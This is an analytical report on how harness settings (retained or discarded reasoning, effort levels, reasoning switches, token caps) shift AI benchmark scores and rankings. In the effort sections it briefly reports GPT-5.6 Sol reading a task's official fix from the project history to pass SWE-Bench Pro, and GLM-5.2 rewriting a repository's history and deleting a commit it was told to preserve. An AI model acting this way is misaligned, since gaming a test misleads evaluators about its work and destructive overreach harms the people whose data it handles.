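| none | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,791 | $23,457 |
| low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,166 | $21,298 |
| medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,090 | $19,285 |
| high | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,705 | $18,817 |
| xhigh | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,317 | $18,147 |
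| max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,098 | $17,332 |

Astra scored higher with the adapter at every effort level, by 36 to 80 points, and each run cost between a third and three-fifths less. With the adapter and effort set to "none", it scored 96.7%, 34 points above its score at maximum effort with the Standard harness. For this model and these games, adding the adapter therefore raised the score more than increasing effort from "none" to maximum.

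The "none" row also makes it hard to attribute the whole difference to retained reasoning. At that setting, Astra should produce little or no hidden reasoning for the adapter to preserve, yet it still scored 61 points higher with the adapter than with the Standard harness. Unless Astra still produces hidden reasoning at "none", most of that gain must come from something else in the adapter. Compaction could explain it, or the adapter may keep more of the model's visible messages, which survive in the Standard harness only as notes. A count of Astra's reasoning tokens at this setting would help show whether it was still reasoning.

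This is the closest the published results come to separating the effects of the two settings. Like OpenAI, ARC Prize published only combined scores for the two. The table shows how much Astra gains from both settings together, so the 36-point gap at maximum effort does not measure the effect of discarded reasoning alone.

With the Standard harness, more reasoning effort did not always produce a higher score. Astra scored 35.2% at "none" but only 17.5% at "low", and ARC Prize doesn't explain the drop. Perhaps at "none" Astra does its working in visible text and saves more of it as notes, while at "low" it does the same work in a short stretch of hidden reasoning, which the harness then discards. If so, the notes from the "none" run should be longer and more detailed than those from the "low" run.

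Another possible explanation is that many games in the "low" run ended early, which would reduce both its cost and its score. The run cost almost $10,000 less than the "medium" run, even though cost falls steadily as effort rises across the other five Standard runs, from $49,791 at "none" to $26,098 at "max". The table has no margins of error, so chance may also have played some part, although a drop of almost 18 points on 55 games would be a lot to attribute to it.

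On ARC-AGI-3, the run at maximum effort was the cheapest with either harness, although higher effort costs more on most benchmarks because the model generates more tokens. The model probably plans better at maximum effort and so needs fewer actions, each of which adds the cost of processing the game's history again. Across 167 combinations of game and effort level that Astra solved with both harnesses, including public games, the adapter runs also used 49% fewer tokens and were about 3.7 times faster.

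Effort made a difference of 45 points with the Standard harness but only 3 points with the adapter. With the adapter, Astra was already close to the highest possible score, so more effort could add very little. At maximum effort it used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average, but RHAE gives no credit beyond 100%. The 3-point difference therefore doesn't show that effort stops mattering once a model keeps its reasoning, and harder games might show a large effect of effort with the adapter too.

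### The ranking in December 2026

By December 2026, leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all scored above 97% with their earlier reasoning available. Their scores without it were much further apart:

| Model | Standard | Provider Adapter | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% | 16.5 points |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100.0% | 29.7 points |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% | 47.7 points |

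The Standard scores come from Faisal, who reported on results that ARC Prize released on December 4. The higher scores also appear in ARC Prize's *Results*, which lists one score per model without naming the harness. Faisal attributes Astra's and Argon's higher scores to the adapter. Fable's 97.7% almost certainly comes from the adapter too, since its Standard score is 81.2% and ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* describes only the Standard and adapter harnesses for models tested on the benchmark.

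The choice of harness changes which model comes first. With the Standard harness, Fable leads Astra by 11 points and Argon by 31. With the adapter, Astra leads Fable by 2 points, and Argon is practically level with Fable.

The results are good evidence that Fable scores higher when the models have only their notes, but weak evidence that Astra scores higher when both can use their earlier work. If all 55 games count equally, each is worth about 1.8 points, so Fable's lead with the Standard harness is about six games, while Astra's lead with the adapter is little more than one. Astra's own adapter scores varied by more than this lead when only the effort setting changed.

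Fable may write better notes, since the Standard harness tests what a model writes down as well as how well it plays. Fable might also be quicker to work out a game again from a few frames. A tester could check by giving each model the other's notes and seeing whether the scores depend on the notes or the model.

Adapter scores near 100% also make progress between versions hard to see. OpenAI's best Standard score rose from 62.7% with GPT-6 Astra to 70.3% with GPT-6.2 Astra, while its best adapter score could rise only from 99.9% to 100%. The Standard harness still distinguishes between models this strong, although it partly measures how well they manage without their earlier reasoning.

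Unfinished games may account for some of the Standard losses. When a model doesn't produce a complete set of outputs, ARC Prize marks the remaining tasks as incorrect. It also announced a hard limit on the cost of each game after its test of Claude Opus 4.8 went over $10,000. With the Standard harness, a model has to work out the game again at every step and uses up its budget faster, so such a limit would be more likely to stop it. A score of 49.8% could mean that Argon played many games badly or that it left many unfinished, and the difference would matter to someone choosing a model.

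The *Results* list makes such comparisons harder because it combines scores from both harnesses in one column. Its 7.78% for GPT-5.6 comes from the Standard harness, while its 99.95% for GPT-6 matches the adapter score. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* admits that the outlet's launch coverage compared these two figures without mentioning the harness. The same problem affects less famous entries, such as Claude Sonnet 5.5's 72.44%, which would put it slightly ahead of GPT-6.2 Astra if it came from the Standard harness and almost 28 points behind if it came from the adapter.

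## Coding, tool-use and search benchmarks: when discarded reasoning costs much or little

The ARC-AGI-3 results combine the effects of retained reasoning and compaction. On other benchmarks, several groups have removed a model's earlier reasoning and changed little or nothing else. The effect on scores ranged from a loss of 51 points to a gain of 19, so no standard correction can convert a score without retained reasoning into a score with it.

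### The published tests

The best-known figures come from companies with an interest in the result. In May 2025, while promoting its Responses API, OpenAI reported that returning a model's reasoning between tool calls improved the model's SWE-bench results by about 3%. OpenAI didn't name the model, but its newest reasoning models then were o3 and o4-mini. According to The Decoder, OpenAI's *GPT-5 prompting guide* says GPT-5 scored 73.9% on Tau-Bench Retail with Chat Completions and 78.2% with Responses and retained reasoning. The benchmark has 115 tasks in which the model acts as a shop's customer-service agent, so the gain is about five tasks.

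Cursor, which makes a coding agent and works with OpenAI to adapt it to new models, found a much larger effect. Removing the reasoning of GPT-5-Codex, a version of GPT-5 for coding, lowered its score on Cursor's private benchmark by 30%. Neither Cursor nor OpenAI says whether its figure is in percentage points or relative to the original score.

MiniMax (2025), a Chinese AI company, tested its M2 model on five benchmarks with and without its earlier reasoning. Removing the reasoning lowered M2's score by 2.2 points on SWE-bench Verified and by 23 points on τ²-bench, a successor to Tau-Bench. MiniMax published these figures to persuade developers to send M2's reasoning back correctly, preferably through its own API, and didn't report the number of runs or margins of error. SWE-bench Verified has 500 tasks, so with one run per condition, the standard error of the difference could be as much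 as 3 points, which is larger than the 2.2-point drop. MiniMax advertises the SWE-bench Verified score M2 achieved with its reasoning retained, 69.4.

Independent researchers have mostly tested open-weight models, whose input they can control exactly. In *The Hidden Costs of Forgetting*, Vallecillos-Ruiz, Bouzenia and colleagues (2026) had DeepSeek-V4-Flash work on 100 SWE-bench Verified tasks with two harnesses, Mini-SWE-agent and Trae agent. In one condition, they deleted all the model's reasoning text after every call. They don't specify whether this text is the model's built-in reasoning, its visible commentary or both.

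*Think or Remember* (Wisznia, Groba Alonso and colleagues, 2026) started each task normally and then continued it twice from the same point, once with the earlier reasoning and once without. The tasks came from HotpotQA, where the model opens numbered paragraphs to answer a question that draws on several of them, and ScienceWorld, a text-based simulation of school science experiments.

*Deletion Sensitivity Is a Property of the Model* (Li, Jia and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on the multi-turn tasks of BFCL, a tool-use benchmark. The researchers removed reasoning only when a new user message arrived, so the models kept it between tool calls within a turn. *On Effectiveness and Efficiency of Agentic Tool-calling and RL Training* (2026) also compared models with and without earlier reasoning on BFCL. *When Can Agents Forget Their Reasoning?* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) used 80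 coding, office, security and web tasks from WorkBuddyBench.

A negative change in the table means that the model did worse without its earlier reasoning.

| Source | Model | Benchmark | When reasoning was removed | Score with | Score without | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Not named | SWE-bench | Between tool calls | Not given | Not given | About −3% |
| OpenAI, via The Decoder | GPT-5 | Tau-Bench Retail | Between calls | 78.2% | 73.9% | −4.3 points |
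| Cursor | GPT-5-Codex | Cursor Bench | Between tool calls | Not given | Not given | −30% |
| MiniMax | M2 | SWE-bench Verified | Earlier rounds | 69.4 | 67.2 | −2.2 points |
| MiniMax | M2 | τ²-bench | Earlier rounds | 87 | 64 | −23 points |
| MiniMax | M2 | BrowseComp | Earlier rounds | 44.0 | 31.4 | −12.6 points |
| MiniMax | M2 | GAIA | Earlier rounds | 75.7 | 67.9 | −7.8 points |
| MiniMax | M2 | xBench | Earlier rounds | 72.0 | 66.0 | −6.0 points |
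| Vallecillos-Ruiz and colleagues | DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Mini-SWE-agent | SWE-bench Verified, 100 tasks | After every call | 72.6% | 75% | +2.4 points |
| Vallecillos-Ruiz and colleagues | DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Trae agent | SWE-bench Verified, 100 tasks | After every call | 74.6% | 77% | +2.4 points |
| Wisznia and colleagues | Qwen3, three sizes | HotpotQA | After every call | 39–44% | 22–25% | −13 to −23 points |
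| Wisznia and colleagues | gpt-oss-20b | HotpotQA | After every call | 21.0% | 11.8% | −9.2 points |
| Wisznia and colleagues | Qwen3, four sizes | ScienceWorld | After every call | 13–16% | 12–15% | −3.9 to +0.8 points |
| Wisznia and colleagues | gpt-oss-20b | ScienceWorld | After every call | 3.4% | 22.7% | +19.3 points |
| Li and colleagues | Baichuan-M2-32B | BFCL multi-turn | At each user message | 51.8% | 0.5% | −51.3 points |
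| Li and colleagues | GLM-Z1-9B | BFCL multi-turn | At each user message | 19.2% | 2.7% | −16.5 points |
| Li and colleagues | Five other models | BFCL multi-turn | At each user message | 15–40% | 15–41% | −1.3 to +3.1 points |
| Li and colleagues | R1-Distill-14B | BFCL multi-turn | At each user message | 0.9% | 4.9% | +3.9 points |
| *On Effectiveness and Efficiency of Agentic Tool-calling and RL Training* | Qwen3-8B and 4B | BFCL multi-turn | Between turns | Not given | Not given | About −3% to −5% |
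| Wang and colleagues | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | WorkBuddyBench, 80 tasks | After every call | 62.7 | 71.8 | +9.1 points |

Li and colleagues measured no loss for Qwen3-8B on BFCL, and their 95% interval allows for a loss of at most 2.2 points. The other BFCL study's 3–5% loss is compatible with this if it is a proportion of the score, because 5% of Qwen3-8B's 34.4% is 1.7 points. If it means percentage points, the two studies appear to disagree.

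### What the model can rebuild

Discarding reasoning may hurt performance only when the model can't recover the lost information from elsewhere, which would explain much of the variation. An agent repairing a program can work out what to do next from its edits in the files and the output of the last failed test. An agent searching the web for an obscure person may have rejected a candidate because two dates didn't match. Once its reasoning is discarded, the conversation still contains the page it opened but not the reason for the rejection, so the agent may consider the same person again.

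This fits M2's results, which show a small loss on SWE-bench Verified and a larger one on BrowseComp, a test of difficult web searches. It also fits the other SWE-bench results. Vallecillos-Ruiz and colleagues found no loss, but with 100 tasks they could easily have missed a loss of 2 or 3 points, so their result is consistent with OpenAI's and MiniMax's.

Wang and colleagues tested the idea more directly by restarting an agent from fixed points in a task and varying how much of its reasoning it could see. The agent scored 0.872 on a rule-based check with either all its reasoning or only the most recent, 0.760 without the most recent reasoning, and 0.675 without any. But once the agent had written the relevant code to disk, clearing its reasoning made no difference to the score, which stayed at 0.759.

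In ordinary runs, the agent later reworked its conclusions or plan in 67% of cases where an important conclusion existed only in the reasoning, compared with 36% where the conclusion was already in code, files or tool output. Within the same task the gap was about 20 points, so some of the difference probably comes from harder tasks.

DeepSeek-V4-Flash did much worse without the visible record than without its reasoning, as this account predicts. When Vallecillos-Ruiz and colleagues deleted only the reasoning, the model solved more than 70 tasks with each of two agents, Mini-SWE-agent and Trae agent. When they instead deleted all tool output before the model could see it, it solved 14 with Mini-SWE-agent and none with Trae agent.

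Discarding the model's reasoning also lengthened its median run by 105% with Mini-SWE-agent and 35% with Trae agent, and the model reread files about twice as often. Keeping just the reasoning from the two latest calls removed most of this effect. The limit of 200 calls per task left room for the extra work. Under a limit of 50, more than half of the runs with discarded reasoning would have reached the limit, because the median run took about 65 calls with one harness and 57 with the other. Discarding the reasoning could then have lowered the score considerably.

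Discarding reasoning should also do less harm when the model writes visible notes. *Plans Fade Fast* (2026) found that removing an earlier plan strongly changed a Llama model's next step but had much less effect one action later, partly because later text repeated parts of the plan. Wisznia and colleagues asked Qwen3-8B to write a note of up to 40 words before each action. On 73 ScienceWorld tasks, it solved 15 with its reasoning, 8 without it, and 11 with notes but no earlier reasoning. The result is in the expected direction, but a difference of three tasks is too small to show that the notes helped.

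### Results that this doesn't explain

The HotpotQA results are a problem for this account. All four models lost 9 to 23 points, even though the paragraphs a model has opened stay in the conversation and a run has at most 12 calls, so the model should be able to reread everything and recover. The number of calls doesn't explain the loss either, since the much longer SWE-bench runs showed no loss.

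The effect of discarding reasoning may depend on whether the model redoes the lost work. Without its earlier reasoning, the model made many more calls on SWE-bench and used about 1.2 to 1.9 times as much computation on ScienceWorld. On HotpotQA, runs without reasoning used no more computation than runs with it, and possibly less. The models may have answered from what they had instead of rereading the paragraphs. The HotpotQA result is only weak evidence of this, because removing reasoning shortens the input, which reduces computation even if the model does the same work.

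ScienceWorld scores also had little room to fall, since the Qwen3 models solved only about 15% of the tasks even with their reasoning. But low scores are probably not the main reason the losses were small, because in a separate set of runs the stronger Qwen3.7-Plus completed 91 of 159 tasks with its reasoning and 87 without it.

Cursor's result is harder to explain because its benchmark also tests coding, where files and test output should preserve most of what matters. Cursor notes that Codex models can't write ordinary messages until the end of a turn. Without their reasoning, they have only their actions and the results to work from, with no commentary on the plan. That could explain why GPT-5-Codex lost more than other models. But if the reasoning text deleted from DeepSeek-V4-Flash included its commentary, that model had none either, and it still solved as many tasks as before. Cursor's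 tasks may also depend more on long plans, but outsiders can't check this because the benchmark is private.

M2's 23-point loss on τ²-bench is surprising for a similar reason. The customer's messages and the results of the model's actions stay visible, so one would expect a loss closer to GPT-5's 4.3 points on the earlier Tau-Bench Retail. M2 may work out in its reasoning how the shop's rules apply to a customer, then fail to work it out again after that reasoning is discarded. Comparing its conversations with reasoning kept and with reasoning discarded could test this, but MiniMax published only the scores.

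The BFCL results show most clearly that the task alone doesn't determine how much discarding reasoning changes a score. All eight models had the same tasks and the same kind of visible record, yet the change ranged from a loss of 51 points to a gain of 4. Model size doesn't predict the change either, because Baichuan-M2-32B almost stopped solving tasks while Qwen3-32B, which is the same size, scored the same as before. When Li and colleagues removed 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100% of Qwen3-32B's earlier reasoning on a smaller set of tasks, its score stayed between 53% and 56.5%.

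The models also behaved differently after losing their reasoning. In one task, Qwen3-8B needed 6 calls with its reasoning and 410 without it, but still succeeded. Baichuan-M2-32B solved another task in 4 calls with its reasoning, but stopped after one call without it. It may have stopped so early because its training included few conversations where its earlier answers appeared without the reasoning that normally comes before them. The loss of a fact it needed is probably not the full explanation.

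Training is therefore a plausible cause of the differences between models. OpenAI trained its 2025 models to manage without reasoning from earlier turns, but says it trained GPT-5.6 end to end with reasoning that persists across turns. The 3% figure from May 2025 may thus understate what newer OpenAI models lose on SWE-bench. Testing whether training is the cause would require training two copies of the same model, one with retained reasoning and one without, and then removing the reasoning from both.

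### When old reasoning makes results worse

In the ScienceWorld test, gpt-oss-20b solved 3 of 88 tasks when it kept its earlier reasoning and 20 when it didn't. Its standard chat template drops reasoning from completed turns, so Wisznia and colleagues had to build a custom format to keep it. The model's poor performance may have come from never having seen this format rather than from the reasoning itself. But the format can't be the whole explanation, because the same model did better on HotpotQA when it kept its reasoning.

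Earlier reasoning can also keep a model pursuing the wrong approach. In one ScienceWorld run, Qwen3.7-Plus produced the same 371 tokens of reasoning at calls 60 and 66, including the suggestion to try moving a cup to the sewer first. Irrelevant reasoning also hurt Qwen3-8B, which solved 6 of 111 tasks when its reasoning was replaced with pieces from other runs, compared with 14 when it had either its own reasoning or none.

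Long reasoning can also use up the context window. In five of the runs with Qwen3-4B, the version that kept its reasoning had no room left for another call, and in one of those, the version without it solved the task. The rest of the history can also hurt performance. When Qwen3-8B carried its history from one ScienceWorld task to the next, it solved 17 of 96 new tasks, but 30 when it started each one fresh. The drop was just as large when the history contained no reasoning, from 26 tasks to 13, so the old actions and results must account for much of it.

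Wang and colleagues' 9-point gain on WorkBuddyBench is harder to interpret. They were promoting a method for compressing reasoning, although deleting all of it was only a control. Almost two-thirds of the gain came from the 20 security tasks, where the score rose by 23 points. Deleting only a random 5% of the reasoning tokens raised the security score by 20 points. If the old reasoning itself were lowering the score, removing 5% should have helped far less than removing all of it, so something else about the unedited security runs may have lowered their scores.

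A model may need its earlier reasoning less in ordinary conversation. *Can Large Language Models Extend Their Agentic Capabilities to Goal Pursuit* (2026) tested Qwen3.8-Flash on four kinds of conversation in which the model pursues a goal, such as persuading someone to donate money. When its earlier reasoning was preserved, the model did worse on three of the four and slightly better on the fourth, which involved bargaining.

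### Discarding reasoning doesn't always save money

Removing reasoning shortens the next request but can make it more expensive. The caching discount applies only up to the first change from the previous request, so if a harness deletes reasoning from the middle of the conversation, the customer pays full price for everything after that point.

Vallecillos-Ruiz and colleagues estimated costs by pricing cached input at a tenth of the normal rate. By that estimate, deleting all reasoning after every call made runs about four times as expensive with Mini-SWE-agent and 1.7 times as expensive with Trae agent, partly because the runs were longer. On WorkBuddyBench, by contrast, the same kind of deletion reduced total token use by 63%.

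Caching rules alone can determine whether keeping or discarding earlier reasoning needs less computation. For one set of recorded Qwen3-8B runs, Wisznia and colleagues calculated that runs without earlier reasoning needed 1.74 times as much computation as runs with it if the server could reuse the text the model had generated. If the server reused nothing, they needed 0.34 times as much.

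## Limits on reasoning within a single call

Many benchmarks take one call per question, so a harness has no earlier reasoning to discard. A tester can still limit how much a model works on a question before it answers by asking for the answer alone, switching reasoning off, choosing a low effort level or capping the number of tokens. Each limit lowers some models' scores far more than others', so it can change which model ranks first.

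### Prompts that ask only for an answer

Before reasoning models, the prompt largely determined whether a model wrote out any working. In *Gemini* (2023), the technical report on its first Gemini models, Google compared Gemini Ultra with OpenAI's GPT-4 on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. It gave scores for two ways of putting the questions:

| Method | Gemini Ultra | GPT-4 |
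|---|---|---|
| Five example questions with answers, no working | 83.7% | 86.4% |
| 32 step-by-step solutions per question | 90.04% | 87.29% |

GPT-4 led Gemini Ultra by 2.7 points when both models had to answer directly, but trailed by about the same margin when both could write out their working. The main text of Google's report compared Gemini's 90.04%, scored with written working, with a previous best of 86.4%, which GPT-4 scored by answering directly. This makes Gemini's lead look like 3.6 points.

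Gemini's 90.04% came partly from answers given without any working. Gemini wrote 32 solutions to each question, and if enough of them agreed, Google used the answer they agreed on. Otherwise, it used the answer Gemini gave without working. With 32 solutions but without this rule, Gemini scored only 85.0%, below GPT-4's 87.29%, so its lead depended more on the rule for choosing an answer than on the reasoning itself.

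Step-by-step prompts should matter less for a reasoning model, which works through problems whether or not the prompt asks it to. In 2022, Kojima and colleagues gained 30 points on GSM8K by adding one sentence to the prompt. In *Wrong and More Confident*, Akimitsu (2026) gave 38 models 60 graduate economics problems and found that adding "Provide a complete explanation." raised accuracy by 6 points. The problems and models differ too much for these two figures to measure a decline, but we would expect a smaller gain if most models now do some reasoning unprompted.

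The 6-point gain also understates how much writing out the working helps, because 58% of the answers included an explanation even when the prompt didn't ask for one. Asking for one raised that share to 93%. If asking helped only by producing those extra explanations, each one would have raised the chance of a correct answer by about 18 points. That figure is rough, since asking may also have improved explanations the models would have written anyway.

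An instruction such as "reply with one letter" restricts some models much more than others. A model without hidden reasoning must answer immediately, while a reasoning model can generate thousands of hidden tokens before printing the letter. Even with hidden reasoning switched off, an answer-only score is an imperfect measure of ability without reasoning, because some models become more accurate when meaningless filler text comes before the answer (Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda, 2026, *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*).

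### Switching reasoning off

Users can't turn off reasoning in some models. OpenAI's API rejects the effort setting "none" for GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol and both GPT-6.2 models. According to UK AISI, Claude Opus 5.5, all the Fable and Mythos models, Google's Pro models and xAI's Grok 4.5 to 4.7 always reason. The "none" row in ARC Prize's results for GPT-6 Astra may therefore come from runs with no effort setting, in which Astra would have reasoned at its default, "medium". Its Standard scores at "none" and "medium" were only 3 points apart, which is consistent with this explanation.

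A model answers well without reasoning only if its developer has trained it to. This is the most likely reason some models have no option to turn reasoning off, since a provider may not want to support a mode that makes its best model look weak.

When Moon (2026) asked Claude Fable 5 to disable thinking in *The Price of Thinking*, the request returned an error, so it was at least clear that the setting hadn't worked. But if a tester asks for "none" through Inspect, the framework leaves the thinking setting out of the request and Fable 5 reasons at its default level, "high". Inspect also omits "none" with the hosts Groq and Together, so the default applies there too. A score labelled "no reasoning" could therefore come from a model that reasoned at length, and the simplest way to find out is to check the number of reasoning tokens.

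Sun, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *What Effort Level Should I Choose?*, measured the effect of the switch on eight models that have one. They gave each model ten attempts at each of the 30 problems in the 2026 AIME, and one attempt at each of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.1, where an agent works on a computer's command line. The "highest" columns give the top level they tested, which was "xhigh" for the GPT and Claude models and "max" for the others.

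| Model | AIME, off | AIME, low | AIME, highest | Terminal-Bench, off | Terminal-Bench, low | Terminal-Bench, highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 55.3% | 96.7% | 99.7% | 66.3% | 76.4% | 82.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 7.3% | 89.7% | 97.0% | 60.7% | 65.2% | 74.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 25.3% | 75.7% | 96.7% | 39.3% | 49.4% | 70.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 79.7% | 72.3% | 97.3% | 75.3% | 57.3% | 75.3% |
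| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 65.0% | 96.3% | 95.3% | 65.2% | 56.2% | 69.7% |
| Inkling | 25.7% | 77.7% | 94.3% | 42.7% | 31.5% | 37.1% |
| GLM-5.2 | 46.0% | – | 90.7% | 58.4% | – | 71.9% |
| Kimi K3 | – | 65.7% | 90.7% | – | 77.5% | 73.0% |

Claude Sonnet 5 leads GPT-5.6 Sol by 24 points on AIME with reasoning off, trails it by 24 points at the "low" setting, and is almost level with it at "xhigh". This reversal is much larger than the one between Gemini Ultra and GPT-4.

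The switch turns off only the separate reasoning stage, so a model can still write its working in the visible answer. On AIME, Sun and colleagues left plenty of room for this by allowing up to 128,000 tokens of output, and they marked only the final answer. Claude Sonnet 5 probably wrote out its working, because its score of 79.7% would be remarkable for a model that answered such problems straight away. GPT-5.6 Terra scored 7.3%, which suggests that it mostly answered straight away. The lengths of the visible answers would settle this. If this guess is right, the scores in the "off" column depend on how much each model writes when it can't reason privately, as well as on how good it is at mathematics.

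An agent can also make up for missing reasoning by taking more steps. GPT-5.6 Luna averaged 21.5 calls with reasoning off and 5.4 at "low" on agent tasks that it solved at every effort level. The runs without reasoning cost 4.6 times as much, mainly because each extra call processed the history again.

On Terminal-Bench, Claude Sonnet 5, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Inkling all scored higher with reasoning off than at "low". Sonnet scored 18 points lower at "low", a difference of 16 tasks, which would be a large gap to arise by chance alone. A low effort level may make a model do less of everything, including writing visible text and trying different approaches. The harness may also have kept visible working from one call to the next but lost hidden reasoning. In that case, turning reasoning off would have left more of the model's working available in later calls.

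### Why "high" differs between providers

Effort levels have no common unit. Sun and colleagues describe how differently developers produce them. OpenAI trained gpt-oss to follow an effort keyword in its instructions. DeepSeek trained separate specialist models with different length penalties, then combined them into one. Moonshot AI trained Kimi K3 with a penalty for exceeding a token budget set for each problem. Thinking Machines Lab trained Inkling with a penalty per token that varied with a numerical effort value. None of these methods ties "high" to a particular amount of reasoning or to another company's "high".

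The available levels and the defaults differ too. The table uses UK AISI's list, with Kimi K3's missing off switch from Sun and colleagues.

| Model | Level if the tester sets nothing | Reasoning can be switched off | Highest level |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | medium | Yes | max |
| GPT-6 Astra | medium | No | max |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | high | No | max |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | medium | No | max |
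| Gemini 3.1 Pro | high | No | high |
| Grok 4.6 | high | No | xhigh |
| Kimi K3 | max | No | max |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | high | Yes | max |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | off | Yes | high |

A tester who runs every model at default settings would therefore compare Kimi K3 at its highest reasoning level with GPT-6 Astra in the middle of its range and Mistral Medium 3.5 without any reasoning. Running every model at "high" is also unequal, because "high" is the top level for Gemini 3.1 Pro, while GPT-6 Astra has two levels above it.

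Some effort labels are also duplicates. *Argo-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of data analysis in large companies, lists several. GLM 5.3 Flash treats "low" and "medium" as "high", Kimi K3 treats "medium" as "high", and Gemini 3.8 Flash treats "extra-high" as "high". A tester who ran GLM 5.3 Flash at "low" and "high" would get two scores from the same setting and might conclude that effort makes no difference to the model's performance.

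Models with similar effort labels and similar results may still generate different amounts of text. In *ScrambleToolBench* (2026), where agents have to find their way through a set of tools, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro performed similarly at "high" effort, but Claude used substantially more tokens. On the basic version of the test, Gemini used between 1,580 and 1,686 tokens whatever the effort level, but raising the level increased the share of episodes it completed from 55% to 100%. At the higher level, Gemini seems to have saved about as many tokens by avoiding failed searches as it used for extra reasoning.

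Older models that take a token budget instead of a label are only slightly easier to match. When ARC Prize tested such models in mid-2025, it found that Gemini's token use followed the budget very loosely, while Claude's followed it more closely (*We tested every major AI reasoning system. There is no clear winner*).

### When more effort helps

More reasoning usually raises scores on hard tasks. *FlagEval Findings Report* (2025) plots accuracy against the tokens each model used and finds that reasoning models consistently beat their non-reasoning versions on hard text problems, using a few thousand extra tokens. The extra reasoning brought no notable gain on questions about images.

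The largest recent gains from higher reasoning effort come from long agent tasks. In *CoworkerBench* (2026), which tests agents as coworkers in an organisation, going from "low" to the highest effort raised Claude Opus 5.5's pass rate by 26.3 points and GPT-6.2 Astra's by 13.5. The models whose reasoning grew most also gained most, and one used 57 times as many reasoning tokens per run at its highest level. Comparing the two models at "low" would therefore understate Opus's ability much more than Astra's.

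Reasoning effort makes little difference when a model already gets nearly everything right. *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (2026) tests whether models can tell which meaning of a word a sentence uses. GPT-5.5's score rose only from 95.0% to 95.6% between its lowest and highest effort levels, while the much weaker GPT-5 Nano's rose from 77.0% to 84.3%. Grok 4.3's score fell by 0.2 points, which is too small a change to mean much.

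A higher score at higher effort doesn't always come from better reasoning. On 44 software repairs from SWE-Bench Pro, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 61.4% at "low" effort and 77.3% at "xhigh". Sun and colleagues found that the project's history contained the official fix, and that Sol had read it on 16% of tasks at "low" and 75% at "xhigh". After they removed the history and restricted internet access, Sol scored 59.1% at both levels. Most of the original 16-point gain therefore probably came from reading the fix, though with so few tasks, the second test could have missed a modest real gain.

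### When more effort lowers the score

A widely cited result against high reasoning effort comes from *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), which tested nine models on nine agent benchmarks. It compared two levels of reasoning for four of the models, and the higher level gave equal or lower accuracy in 21 of 36 comparisons. Sun and colleagues cite this as a finding that more effort reduced accuracy in most runs, but the 21 include ties. If effort had no effect, accuracy would still fall in about half the comparisons by chance, so the result shows only that extra effort made little difference.

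The "high" setting in that study also gave Claude models a small budget. LiteLLM sets it at 4,096 tokens, which is what Inspect assigns to "low". The study therefore provides little evidence of what Claude could have done with a large budget.

Chance also explains many reversals on single tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 76 Terminal-Bench tasks at "high" and 73 at "xhigh", gaining five and losing eight, but Sun and colleagues ran each task only once per level. When they repeated runs on another coding benchmark, such reversals occurred about as often as chance would predict.

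Kimi K3.1 Pro's losses are harder to dismiss. In *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (2026), high effort raised five of six models' scores by 2.7 to 5.7 points but lowered Kimi's by 3.7. The drop was largest on tasks where the agent should notice an unassigned problem. On 28 of these, Kimi passed 52% of runs at its default setting and 27% at high effort. With high effort, it wrote 26% more text but made 54 tool calls per run instead of 89, so it read less of the shared workspace that contained the problem. UK AISI lists "max" as Kimi's default, which would make "high" a reduction. The longer output suggests otherwise, so the host may have applied a different default.

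More effort can also make an agent do too much. On one Terminal-Bench task, GLM-5.2 had to remove secrets from a code repository. At maximum effort it checked its work more but also rewrote the repository's history, deleting a commit that the task required it to preserve. Its run at lower effort passed.

### Token caps and cut-off answers

A token cap can end a call before the model has answered. Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, ran one small open-weight model, Qwen3-8B, on the 1,319 problems of GSM8K and changed only the cap:

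| Cap in tokens | Accuracy | Answers cut off |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.08% | 100% |
| 128 | 4.85% | 99.1% |
| 256 | 51.55% | 59.2% |
| 512 | 92.04% | 3.0% |
| 1,024 | 93.18% | 0.2% |

These runs had the model's thinking mode off. With thinking on and a cap of 256 tokens, the model used them all on reasoning and never wrote an answer. It still scored 8.4%, presumably because the marking program found the right number in some of the unfinished reasoning. At that cap, thinking mode appears to make the model 43 points worse.

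A cap therefore lowers a model's score because its answers are long, not because it lacks ability. *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning* (2026) cut the cap for another small Qwen model from about 8,000 tokens to 2,048. Its average score fell from 62.4% to 31.9%, with 93% of its answers cut off. Two versions of the same model that had learned to reason more briefly scored 61.0% and 62.3% with answers of about 2,000 tokens.

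Cut-off reasoning can be worse than none. *Broken Chains* (2026) restricted models to a fraction of the tokens they normally needed on AIME problems, and Gemini scored 17% with truncated reasoning and 67% with no reasoning. The paper suggests that incomplete reasoning leads to wrong answers, but running out of tokens before the answer could produce the same result. With a tenth of their usual tokens, the OpenAI and DeepSeek models scored 0%, while Grok scored 83%.

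A token cap can affect how models compare. Suppose two models attempt the same 100 tasks with a cap of 8,000 tokens, and one reasons briefly while the other reasons at length.

| Result | Brief model | Lengthy model |
|---|---|---|
| Finished, correct | 76 | 63 |
| Finished, wrong | 22 | 7 |
| Cut off | 2 | 30 |
| Accuracy over all tasks | 76% | 63% |
| Accuracy over finished tasks | 78% | 90% |

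Testers usually count a cut-off answer as wrong, which puts the model that writes less 13 points ahead. If they exclude cut-off answers, the model that writes more leads by 12 points.

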